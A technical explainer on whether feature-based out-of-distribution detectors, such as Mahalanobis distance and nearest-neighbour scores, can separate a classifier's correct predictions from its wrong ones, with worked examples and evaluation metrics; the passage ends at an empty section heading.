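# Can feature-based out-of-distribution detectors tell correct predictions from incorrect ones?

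## Two questions asked of a detector: is the input unfamiliar, and is the prediction wrong?

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that sorts images, texts or recordings into a fixed list of classes, and it returns one of those classes even for an input that belongs to none of them. A detector gives each input a score, and a low score is a reason to withhold the classifier's answer or pass the case to a person. Failure detection uses the same kind of score to separate the classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data. In one large family of detectors, being good at identifying unfamiliar inputs often doesn't make a detector good at failure detection.

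### From input to label to score

Consider a classifier with just two classes, ape and bear, a toy case from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Its input is an image, which for the network is a long list of pixel values. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers in a hidden layer, meaning any layer before the output layer, form the feature vector. The output layer then turns the last feature vector into one raw score per class, and these raw scores are the logits. In the notation of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, the logits are

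$$g(h) = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $W$ holds the output layer's weights and $b$ its constants.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 3 for ape and 1 for bear become probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and the label is the class with the larger probability, ape. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the network divides all the probability between ape and bear, its only two classes, even for a picture of a house number.

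A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, where higher means more trustworthy, and the system's designer picks a threshold $\tau$. The system outputs the predicted label if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and withholds it otherwise. A detector used this way is a gate.

A detector works the same way whether the aim is to stop unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions, but the labels used to evaluate it differ. They mark each input as familiar or unfamiliar in the first case, and each prediction as correct or incorrect in the second.

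### Two families of score

Feature-based detectors compute a score from the network's hidden-layer features, without using the output layer. Typically, the score is low when the input's feature vector is far from those of the training data, which means that the network represents the input in an unusual way.

Confidence-based detectors compute the score from the output layer's logits or softmax probabilities. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class (88% in the example above). Others use the entropy of the probabilities, the largest logit, or an "energy" that combines all the logits.

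Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) draw the line this way in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, but not every paper does. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) define a score as confidence-based if it uses either the output layer or the penultimate layer, the last hidden one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier classify scores computed from penultimate-layer features as feature-based. Anyone comparing averages for "feature-based methods" across papers should check which definition each paper uses.

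### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Familiar, or in-distribution (ID), inputs come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs come from a different one. The distribution can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the true label is still one of the classifier's classes, as with a photograph of an ape whose breed never appeared in training. Under new-class shift, which many papers call "semantic shift", the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, as with the house number.

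For the house number, the answer to both questions is yes. The input is unfamiliar, and the prediction is wrong because neither available label is correct, so a detector that rejects the input also catches an error. But the classifier may well label the unseen ape "ape", in which case a detector that flags the image correctly identifies an unfamiliar input but rejects a correct prediction.

A classifier can also be wrong about familiar inputs. It may label a poor photograph of an ordinary ape "bear", perhaps because the image lacks the necessary evidence or because the model fits the data badly. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept that photograph, but a detector of failures should reject it. Strictly, then, the two questions coincide only on unfamiliar inputs, or on all inputs if the classifier makes no mistakes on familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues propose excluding errors on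 familiar inputs from the evaluation when studying new-class shift, so that they do not confound the result.

They also point out that "unfamiliar" is loosely defined under covariate shift, because it is unclear how different an ape must be from the training apes to count. It is much clearer whether a prediction is wrong, given the true label.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls rejecting covariate-shifted inputs controversial, since people generally want a classifier to cope with them. The survey makes an exception for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a designer may want predictions only on data that match the training distribution. That policy seems defensible, but it rejects even correct predictions on unfamiliar scans, so a detector's success at enforcing it is not evidence that the detector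 finds errors.

### One baseline, then separate fields

The idea of letting a classifier abstain is much older than deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, described it as 60 years old. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, credited Cordella and colleagues with first proposing, in 1995, that neural networks use softmax outputs to decide when to abstain.

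The modern form of both questions comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). They studied two tasks, predicting whether a trained classifier will get a test example wrong and predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution. They proposed MSP as the baseline for both and tested it on images, text and speech.

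They judged it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so it is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MSP reached 93% at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones and 95% at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs in a separate collection of scenes.

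The probabilities were misleading if taken literally, though. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average predicted probability of 91%. MSP was useful for ranking examples because wrong and unfamiliar ones tended to score lower than correct ones, even when all the scores were high.

After that, researchers increasingly studied the two tasks separately. The term "OOD detection" emerged in 2017, according to Yang and colleagues, and most work under that name came to focus on new-class shift. Researchers interested in prediction errors used other names, such as misclassification detection and selective classification, and mostly tested on familiar data.

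*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) describes how the two tasks came to have separate benchmarks. Misclassification detection needed only a single dataset, such as CIFAR-10. For OOD detection, researchers commonly paired CIFAR-10 with very different inputs, such as house numbers or synthetic noise. Neither set-up could show whether a score that did well on one task also did well on the other. When Kim and colleagues tested both tasks, they found that a score that did well on one often did not do well on the other.

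Jaeger and colleagues observed that researchers regularly presented OOD detectors as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but tested only whether the detectors could spot outliers. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that most work still treated detecting failures and detecting outliers as separate problems.

### Measuring each task

AUROC can measure performance on either task, but the two tasks compare different pairs. AUROC-OOD is the chance that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. AUROC-f (f for failure) is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, regardless of whether the inputs are ID or OOD.

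Suppose that a detector scores six inputs, and that the unfamiliar ones are cases of covariate shift, so that the classifier can get them right:

| Input | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | correct |
| Familiar | 0.8 | wrong |
| Familiar | 0.7 | correct |
| Unfamiliar | 0.4 | correct |
| Unfamiliar | 0.3 | wrong |
| Unfamiliar | 0.2 | correct |

Every familiar input scores higher than every unfamiliar one, so AUROC-OOD is 9 of 9 pairs, or 100%. AUROC-f compares each of the four correct predictions with each of the two wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The correct prediction at 0.9 scores higher than both wrong ones. Those at 0.7 and 0.4 score higher than only the wrong one at 0.3, and the one at 0.2 scores higher than neither. AUROC-f is therefore 4 of 8 pairs, or 50%, which shows that a score can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still do no better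 than chance at separating correct from wrong predictions.

Suppose the six scores stay the same, but the three unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, so the predictions on them are all wrong. There are now two correct predictions and four wrong ones, which again make eight pairs, and the correct prediction has the higher score in seven of them. AUROC-f rises to 87.5%, even though the detector has not changed. It would be 100% without the one familiar error, which Jaeger and colleagues would leave out. On a benchmark built only from new-class shift, a detector of unfamiliar inputs can easily look like a detector of errors.

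AUROC-f has its own limitation in that it ignores how often the classifier is wrong. This matters little when all the scores being compared come from one fixed classifier. But some methods change the training, and Jaeger and colleagues note that such a method could make the classifier less accurate and still improve AUROC-f by adding errors that are easy to detect.

Selective classification evaluates a gate by its coverage, the share of inputs whose predictions it accepts, and its selective risk, the error rate among the accepted predictions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct predictions tend to score higher than incorrect ones, generally lowers selective risk too.

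Geifman and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-100 classifier that is wrong on about 29% of test images when it answers on all of them. If it answers only on the half with the highest MSP, its error rate falls to about 6%. A perfect ranking would reduce the selective risk to zero at 71% coverage by rejecting exactly the misclassified 29%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, and lower is better. Accepting the six inputs in the table one at a time, from the top, gives selective risks of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, and 1/3, which average about 0.30. A perfect ranking of the same predictions would get 0.09, and a random one about 0.33 on average.

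So by AURC this detector looks slightly better than random, although its AUROC-f is exactly 50%. AURC depends heavily on the top of the ranking, where selective risk is calculated from only a few predictions. Here the first accepted prediction happens to be correct, which lowers the average. A single high-scoring error can also raise it substantially, since one error among two accepted predictions gives a selective risk of one half.

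Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect and propose a variant, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It weights accepted errors by how often they occur among all inputs, instead of among the accepted ones only, and then averages over coverage as before. The result is the average rate of undetected failures. It also has a simple relation to AUROC-f and to the classifier's accuracy, $acc$:

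$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot acc \cdot (1 - acc) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - acc)^2$$

The first term is the amount that ranking errors add, and the second is the value that a perfect ranking would give. For the six inputs, accuracy is 2/3 and AUROC-f is 1/2, so the formula gives 1/6, the same value as for a random score.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. A narrow lead on AURC alone therefore deserves some caution.

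## How feature-based detectors score an input

The best-known feature-based detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a cloud of data while allowing for the cloud's shape. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied it to the hidden layers of trained classifiers. Most other feature-based scores modify this detector or replace one of its steps.

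### The Mahalanobis detector, step by step

The designer first chooses a hidden layer. In an image network, this layer usually outputs a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly a particular pattern occurs at each place in the image. Averaging each map gives one number, so a layer with 512 maps yields a feature vector $h$ of 512 numbers. These averages reflect how strongly each pattern occurs overall, but not where it occurs.

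The designer then runs the training images through the network and computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each class $c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images with label $c$, $y_i$ is the label of image $i$, and $h_i$ is its feature vector. The mean is the centre of the class's feature vectors, and the covariance matrix describes how widely they spread in each direction.

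For a new input $x$ with feature vector $h$, the detector computes the distance to every class, keeps the smallest, and negates it so that a higher score means a more familiar input:

$$d_c(x) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c) \qquad s(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma_c^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the class varies a lot. (Strictly, $d_c$ is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but taking the root would not change the ranking.)

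Suppose there are only two features. The ape class is centred at (0, 0) and the bear class at (6, 0), and in both classes the features are uncorrelated, with variance 4 for the first and 1 for the second. An input at (2, 0) has a variance-scaled distance of 4/4 = 1 from ape and 16/4 = 4 from bear, so its score is −1. An input at (0, 2) has the same Euclidean distance from the ape centre, but its variance-scaled distance is 4/1 = 4 from ape and 13 from bear, so its score is −4.

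The detector finds the nearest class without using the network's predicted label, so the score is the same whether or not the two agree. The output layer's weights $W$ and constants $b$ do not appear in the formula. The training labels do matter, because they determine which images are averaged into each class mean. Lee and colleagues found that labelling images by their nearest class was about as accurate as using softmax, so the nearest class and the predicted label presumably agree on most familiar images.

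### When the classes share one covariance

The version above, with a separate matrix for each class, follows Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. Lee and colleagues used a single matrix for all classes, still measuring each training image's deviation from its own class mean:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

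where $N$ is the total number of training images. One reason to do this is practical. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a matrix estimated from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse. Pooling the classes gives 50,000 points.

Sharing the matrix also ties the detector to softmax. If each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the density of class $c$ at $h$ is proportional to

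$$e^{-d_c/2} = e^{-h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h/2}\cdot e^{\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c/2}$$

The exponent of the last factor has the form of a logit, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and a constant. The factor before it is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum, but it remains in the Mahalanobis score.

In the toy example, inputs at (0, 0) and (0, 10) both get a softmax probability of about 99% for ape if the classes are equally common, because the difference between their distances to ape and bear is 9 in each case. Their Mahalanobis scores are 0 and −100.

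Real features fit the Gaussian model only roughly. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested each class's feature vectors for normality and rejected it. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the Mahalanobis detector's uneven performance across models to large variations in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the Gaussian assumption. Scaling every vector to length one before computing the means and covariance consistently improved detection across 44 models.

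### Which layer to measure

Early layers of an image network respond to simple local patterns such as edges, textures and small marks, while late layers respond more to whatever distinguishes the classes. Many papers apply the Mahalanobis detector to the last hidden layer, which can be a poor choice if a mark is what makes an image unfamiliar.

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on chest X-rays. They trained a network to distinguish two conditions, pasted grey squares onto some of the test images, and measured the distance after every operation in the network. The last hidden layer detected the squares badly, and earlier layers did better. When they used a white ring instead, performance peaked at a different depth.

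The next experiments used real differences between scans. A network trained on scans without medical devices had to flag scans with pacemakers, and one trained on men's scans had to flag women's. For pacemakers, AUROC-OOD was 57% at the last hidden layer and 75% at the best layer. For women's scans, it was 56% and 72%. Both best layers were in the later half of the network, so the rule of using early layers for marks and late layers for classes is only a rough guide. A designer can identify the best layer only by testing on the unfamiliar images, which usually isn't possible in advance.

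A detector can instead combine layers, as Lee and colleagues did by taking a weighted sum of the scores from all of them. They also tried shifting each pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, because this tends to reduce the distance more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, MSP rejected 32% of house-number images, and the single-layer score without the pixel shift rejected 55%. Combining layers raised the rejection rate to 91%, and adding the pixel shift raised it to 96%.

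The weights are the awkward part. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that those that worked best for the squares made detection of the rings worse, and vice versa. Their multi-branch version therefore divides the network into parts, or branches, and computes a separate distance for each:

$$d_{\text{branch}}(x) = \sum_{\ell\,\in\,\text{branch}} \frac{d^{\ell}(x)-m^{\ell}}{\sigma^{\ell}}$$

Here $d^{\ell}$ is the smallest class distance at layer $\ell$, and $m^{\ell}$ and $\sigma^{\ell}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that distance on the training images. Normalizing with them stops any one layer from dominating the sum. Each branch has its own threshold, and the system flags an image if any branch does.

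With four branches, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on familiar images and its accuracy on unfamiliar ones) of 71% on pacemakers and women's scans together, compared with 68% for an optimised weighted sum. The researchers searched for thresholds that suited those two tasks, so 71% is closer to an upper bound than to the accuracy a designer should expect.

### Changing what counts as far

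Relative Mahalanobis keeps the layer but changes the reference point. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to all the training data, without regard to class, and subtract the distance to it:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,\{d_c(x)-d_0(x)\}$$

where $d_0$ is the distance to the overall Gaussian. Their reason was that the ordinary distance is a sum over many directions in feature space, most of which may be useless. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two, and the rest swamped them. In directions where the classes do not differ, $d_c$ and $d_0$ are nearly equal and cancel. AUROC-OOD rose from 75% to 81%.

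The subtraction can make an unusual input look normal. In the toy example, ape and bear do not differ in the second feature, so (0, 10) gets the same relative score as (0, 0). With a large pretrained network that Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative score also did slightly worse than the ordinary distance (93% against 94%).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) found that the most useful directions depend on the unfamiliar dataset, and choosing them for one dataset can hurt detection on another. A correction computed from familiar data alone cannot fully solve this problem.

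**Nearest neighbours.** Sun and colleagues dispense with the Gaussians. They scale each feature vector to length one and use the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector:

$$s(x) = -\lVert \bar h-\bar h_{(k)}\rVert \qquad \bar h = h/\lVert h\rVert$$

where $\bar h_{(k)}$ is that training vector, also scaled. They used $k$ = 50 for CIFAR-10. The score doesn't even need the training labels. On five unfamiliar datasets it wrongly accepted 29% of images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis.

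**Gram matrices.** Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, look at which patterns occur together. If the rows of a matrix $F$ hold a layer's feature maps, written out as lists, then each entry of the Gram matrix $FF^\top$ measures how strongly two maps are active in the same places. Such matrices capture texture and style. (The full method also raises the activations to powers of up to 10, to emphasise the strongest ones.)

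For each class, the detector records the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images that the network assigned to that class. It then compares a new image's values with the ranges for its predicted class. A value inside its range has a deviation of zero, while a value of 12 against a range of 2 to 10 has a deviation of (12 − 10)/10 = 0.2. The detector sums the deviations within each layer, divides each sum by that layer's typical deviation, adds the results across layers and negates the total. The score therefore depends on the predicted class, but not on its margin over the other classes.

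**The residual.** Training features tend to lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full feature space, rather as points on a sheet of paper occupy only two of three dimensions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, find the main directions of the training data and measure how much of a new feature vector lies outside them:

$$s(x) = -\lVert (h-o)^{\perp}\rVert$$

where $\perp$ marks the part perpendicular to the main subspace. The origin $o = -W^{+}b$, with $W^{+}$ the pseudoinverse of $W$, comes from the output layer, so the classifier's weights do enter the calculation, but only to fix the point from which to measure. The score contains no information about which class the input resembles.

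**The size of the feature vector.** The simplest score is the sum of the absolute values of the features, $\sum_i |h_i|$, which tends to be larger for familiar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat both this score and the residual as separate from the classification layer. This score uses the vector's length as a signal, whereas Sun and colleagues and Müller and Hein deliberately remove it. The score is fairly weak on its own. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measured an average AUROC-OOD of 75% using a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

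### Scores on the border

Four popular scores combine features with the output layer. ViM adds the energy, computed from the logits $l_c$, to the residual:

$$s(x) = \log\sum_c e^{l_c}-\alpha\lVert (h-o)^{\perp}\rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ brings the average residual on the training data up to the scale of the average largest logit.

GradNorm, the score that Huang and colleagues proposed, starts from the gap between the softmax probabilities and a uniform distribution, and measures how sharply that gap would change if the output layer's weights changed. This sounds like a new source of information, but their derivation reduces it to a product:

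$$s(x) = \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_c |1-C\,p_c|\Big)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p_c$ the probability of class $c$. The first bracket is the size of the feature vector. The second depends only on the probabilities, and for two classes at 50% each it is zero, however large the features are. On ImageNet the probability term alone reached 82%, and the product 86%.

NNGuide, from Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiplies a confidence score, by default the energy, by the input's similarity to its nearest training examples:

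$$s(x) = e(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}\cos(h_{(i)},h)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the energy score, signed so that higher means more confident. The sum runs over the $k$ training examples with the largest product of energy score and cosine similarity. The method uses similarity because it falls far from the training data, where confidence can stay high. In the NNGuide paper's ImageNet tests, NNGuide reached 96% on the RegNet network, compared with 93% for energy alone. GradNorm reached only 63% on RegNet, compared with 93% on another network, so the rankings of these scores can depend heavily on the model.

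fDBD, short for fast decision boundary based detector, measures how far the feature vector would have to move for the label to change. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, average this distance over all classes other than the predicted one, $\hat y$, and divide by the distance from the mean $\mu$ of all training features:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y}\frac{l_{\hat y}-l_c}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

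where $w_c$ is the row of $W$ for class $c$. They present it as a way to use the feature space, yet the numerator is simply the predicted class's lead over each rival in the logits.

It is no surprise, then, that papers sort these scores differently. In their later study of medical images, Anthony and Kamnitsas list GradNorm as confidence-based and Gram matrices as feature-based, while Huang and colleagues put GradNorm in a "gradient" category of its own. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier group NNGuide and fDBD together as "geometry-aware". What each formula takes from the classifier is less open to dispute:

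| Score | Uses the predicted class? | Uses the output layer's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (also multi-branch and relative) | No | No |
| Nearest neighbours | No | No |
| Size of the feature vector | No | No |
| Residual | No | Only to set the origin |
| Gram matrices | Yes | Only through the predicted class |
| ViM | No | Yes, through the logits |
| GradNorm | No | Yes, through the probabilities |
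| NNGuide | No | Yes, through the energy |
| fDBD | Yes | Yes |

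## Why distance from the training data does not track error

On data similar to its training data, a classifier makes most of its errors near the boundary between two classes, where the evidence barely favors one label over the other. Distance from the training data grows when the feature vector moves away from the nearest class in any direction, but in a network with hundreds of features, most directions have little effect on the label. An input can therefore be easy to classify even if it is far from the training data, or hard to classify even if it is close.

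### An example with 512 features

Suppose a network has 512 features and two equally common classes, ape and bear. Only the first feature, $h_1$, differs between them. It is Gaussian with variance 1 in both classes, and its mean is +2 for apes and −2 for bears. The other 511 features are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible classifier predicts "ape" when $h_1$ is positive and "bear" when it is negative. It misclassifies 2.3% of inputs, those where $h_1$ is more than two standard deviations from its class mean in the direction of the other class.

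The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class is

$$d(x) = (|h_1|-2)^2 + \sum_{i=2}^{512} h_i^2$$

The first term averages 0.9 for correct predictions and 2.8 for wrong ones, because a misclassified input usually sits near the boundary, almost two units from either mean. But the sum over the noise features has a standard deviation of 32, much larger than this difference of about 1.9, so AUROC-f is about 52%.

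MSP depends only on the first feature:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4|h_1|}}$$

Wrong predictions lie an average of 0.4 units from the boundary and correct ones 2.1 units, so MSP separates them well, with an AUROC-f of about 96%.

If every input shifts by 10 units along one of the noise features, as might happen with a new camera, the classifier is exactly as accurate as before. The squared distance rises by 100 on average, which gives an AUROC-OOD of about 98%. MSP doesn't change, so its AUROC-OOD is exactly 50%.

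| Score | AUROC-f on familiar inputs | AUROC-OOD after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, all 512 features | 52% | 98% |
| Squared distance, first feature only | 90% | 50% |
| MSP | 96% | 50% |

A gate that used the full distance and accepted 95% of familiar inputs would reject about 89% of the shifted ones. Nearly 98% of the predictions on those rejected inputs would have been correct.

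The middle row shows why distance can seem like a sensible error detector in theory. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, sketch the two kinds of score in two dimensions. Softmax confidence flags points near a boundary, and a density score, a close relative of the Mahalanobis distance, flags points outside the clusters of training data. In the sketch, the boundary runs through the empty space between clusters, so the density score usually flags whatever softmax flags. With only the first feature, distance does catch most errors, at 90%. It falls short of MSP partly because an input at $h_1 = 5$ is far from both means but obviously an ape. Adding the 511 noise features obscures this signal.

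### Softmax learns the chance of being right

The MSP formula above gives the exact probability that the prediction is correct, because the example assumes an ideal classifier. Training makes real networks approximate this. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. Over the training distribution, this average is smallest when the softmax probabilities equal the true probabilities of each label given the input. In a network that reached this minimum, an MSP of 80% would mean an 80% chance of being right.

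No score can have a higher AUROC-f than one that ranks inputs by their true chance of being classified correctly. So 96% is the highest possible AUROC-f in the 512-feature example, and the remaining 4% comes from errors that look just like correct predictions.

Xia and Bouganis use this argument to predict that the further a score is from the softmax probabilities, the less well it will separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. For the same reason, they expect the size of the feature vector and the residual not to help find misclassified familiar inputs.

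They also show that moving away from softmax can improve OOD detection by making failure detection worse. With a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes, the energy score separated familiar images from photographs in the iNaturalist species collection better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) did. But it was no better than MSP at separating the iNaturalist photographs from *correctly classified* familiar images. Its advantage came from the misclassified familiar images, whose scores moved closer to those of the correctly classified ones, making errors harder to detect.

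Cross-entropy training minimizes the average loss over the training distribution, so it constrains the predicted probabilities only where there are training data. There is therefore good reason to expect MSP to find errors on familiar inputs, less reason on mildly shifted inputs, and almost none on inputs unlike anything in the training set.

### The same split in trained networks

In a real network, a few feature directions can hold most of the information that separates the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, rotated the 512 final features of a CIFAR-10 network into principal components, which are new axes ordered by how much the training data vary along them. A simple classifier that used only the first nine components reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as one that used all 512. A classifier that used the other 503 reached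 only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then tested which components helped to detect house-number images. Distance along the last 503 components alone had an AUROC-OOD of 94%, the same as the full Mahalanobis distance, while distance along the first nine had 88%. A version that ignored the classes and measured distance from the overall mean also reached 94%. Distance therefore detected unfamiliar images mostly through directions that contribute almost nothing to the label. They did not measure AUROC-f, so their experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how badly distance ranks errors.

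A second experiment separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained networks on a standard set of handwritten digits mixed with ambiguous ones, such as shapes that could be read as either of two numbers. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. The ambiguous digits are familiar because the training set contains many of them, but even a perfect classifier will often get their labels wrong.

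The entropy of the softmax probabilities separated ambiguous digits from clear ones. It was unreliable on pictures of clothing, where networks trained on the same data could give the same picture low, intermediate or high entropy. The density of the training data around the feature vector separated clothing from digits, at least in a network whose training preserved distances between inputs, but clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities.

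As Mukhoti and colleagues enlarged the training set, feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed roughly constant. This makes sense because adding thousands of ambiguous digits makes such shapes common in the training data but no easier to label. More data can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data.

### Features do hold the error signal

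Feature vectors still contain at least as much information about errors as MSP does, because the network computes its logits, and therefore MSP, from them. The problem comes from reducing the vector to its distance from one class.

In the 512-feature example, the squared distances to ape and bear share the same 511 noise terms. Subtracting one from the other removes them all:

$$d_{\text{bear}}(x)-d_{\text{ape}}(x) = (h_1+2)^2-(h_1-2)^2 = 8h_1$$

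Half of this, $4h_1$, is exactly the log-odds of ape against bear, which softmax converts into a probability. Comparing the two distances therefore gives the best possible score for finding errors, even though each distance is nearly useless alone. The usual Mahalanobis score uses only the smaller distance, so it loses this comparison.

Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, also cancels the noise here. Its AUROC-f would be about 95%, and its AUROC-OOD after the shift would drop from 98% to 50%. But the cancellation relies on the noise having the same spread in every class, which may not be true of real features.

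Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, built a score on this kind of comparison. Their Trust Score first discards the training examples in sparse regions of each class, which may be outliers. It then divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class:

$$\text{Trust}(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

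A ratio below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one, which suggests that the prediction may be wrong. If we measure distances to the class means instead of to individual training examples, the square of this ratio in the 512-feature example is $1 + 8|h_1|/d(x)$. Since $d(x)$ typically varies by only about 6%, the ranking depends almost entirely on $|h_1|$, and AUROC-f is again about 96%.

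Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. They point out that this does not guarantee that the score will find errors, because the best possible classifier also makes some. In the 512-feature example, the classifier is already the best possible, so the theorem does not cover its 2.3% of errors, even though the score ranks them well.

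In "To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier", the Trust Score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on five small datasets with few input variables. This held for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On larger image datasets, the Trust Score brought little or no improvement, and the paper describes the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

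One possible reason is that the noise no longer cancels, because the published score uses the nearest training example in each class, and different examples have different noise. But reducing the features to 20 dimensions, which should remove much of the noise, made little difference. Another possibility is that there was little left to gain. The Trust Score's advantage over confidence shrank as a digit classifier was trained to higher accuracy.

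**Learning from labelled errors.** A more direct approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the feature vector whether the network's answer is wrong. In the 512-feature example, logistic regression fitted separately to the inputs labelled "ape" and those labelled "bear" could recover the ideal score. But an accurate network makes few errors to learn from. In this example, 10,000 labelled inputs would contain only about 230 errors, split between two probes with 512 weights each.

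*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses labelled errors more sparingly. For each class, its monitor stores feature vectors from correctly classified training images, keeping only those in the densest regions. It also collects the vectors of misclassified training images from that class. It sets a threshold by comparing how far the correct and misclassified images are from the stored vectors, and rejects a new prediction if its average distance from them exceeds that threshold. The errors affect only the threshold. The score is still a distance from typical members of the class, so using the errors does not improve the ranking within a class. On CIFAR-10, the distances of correct and misclassified training images overlapped.

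In 16 tests with new classes, SENA tied for the best average rank among five monitors and comfortably beat MSP in most of the tests. But tests with new classes overstate how well any good detector of unfamiliar inputs can detect errors.

Labels can also be used to choose the reference data from which distance is measured. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance to text that a language model generates. Such models have enormous training sets that are usually not public, so there is no obvious set of familiar examples to use as the reference. The method instead uses a correctness criterion to select reference tokens (words or pieces of words), then averages the distances of a new answer's tokens from that reference. There is much more reason to expect this distance to track error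 than a distance from all the training data.

### High confidence far from the training data

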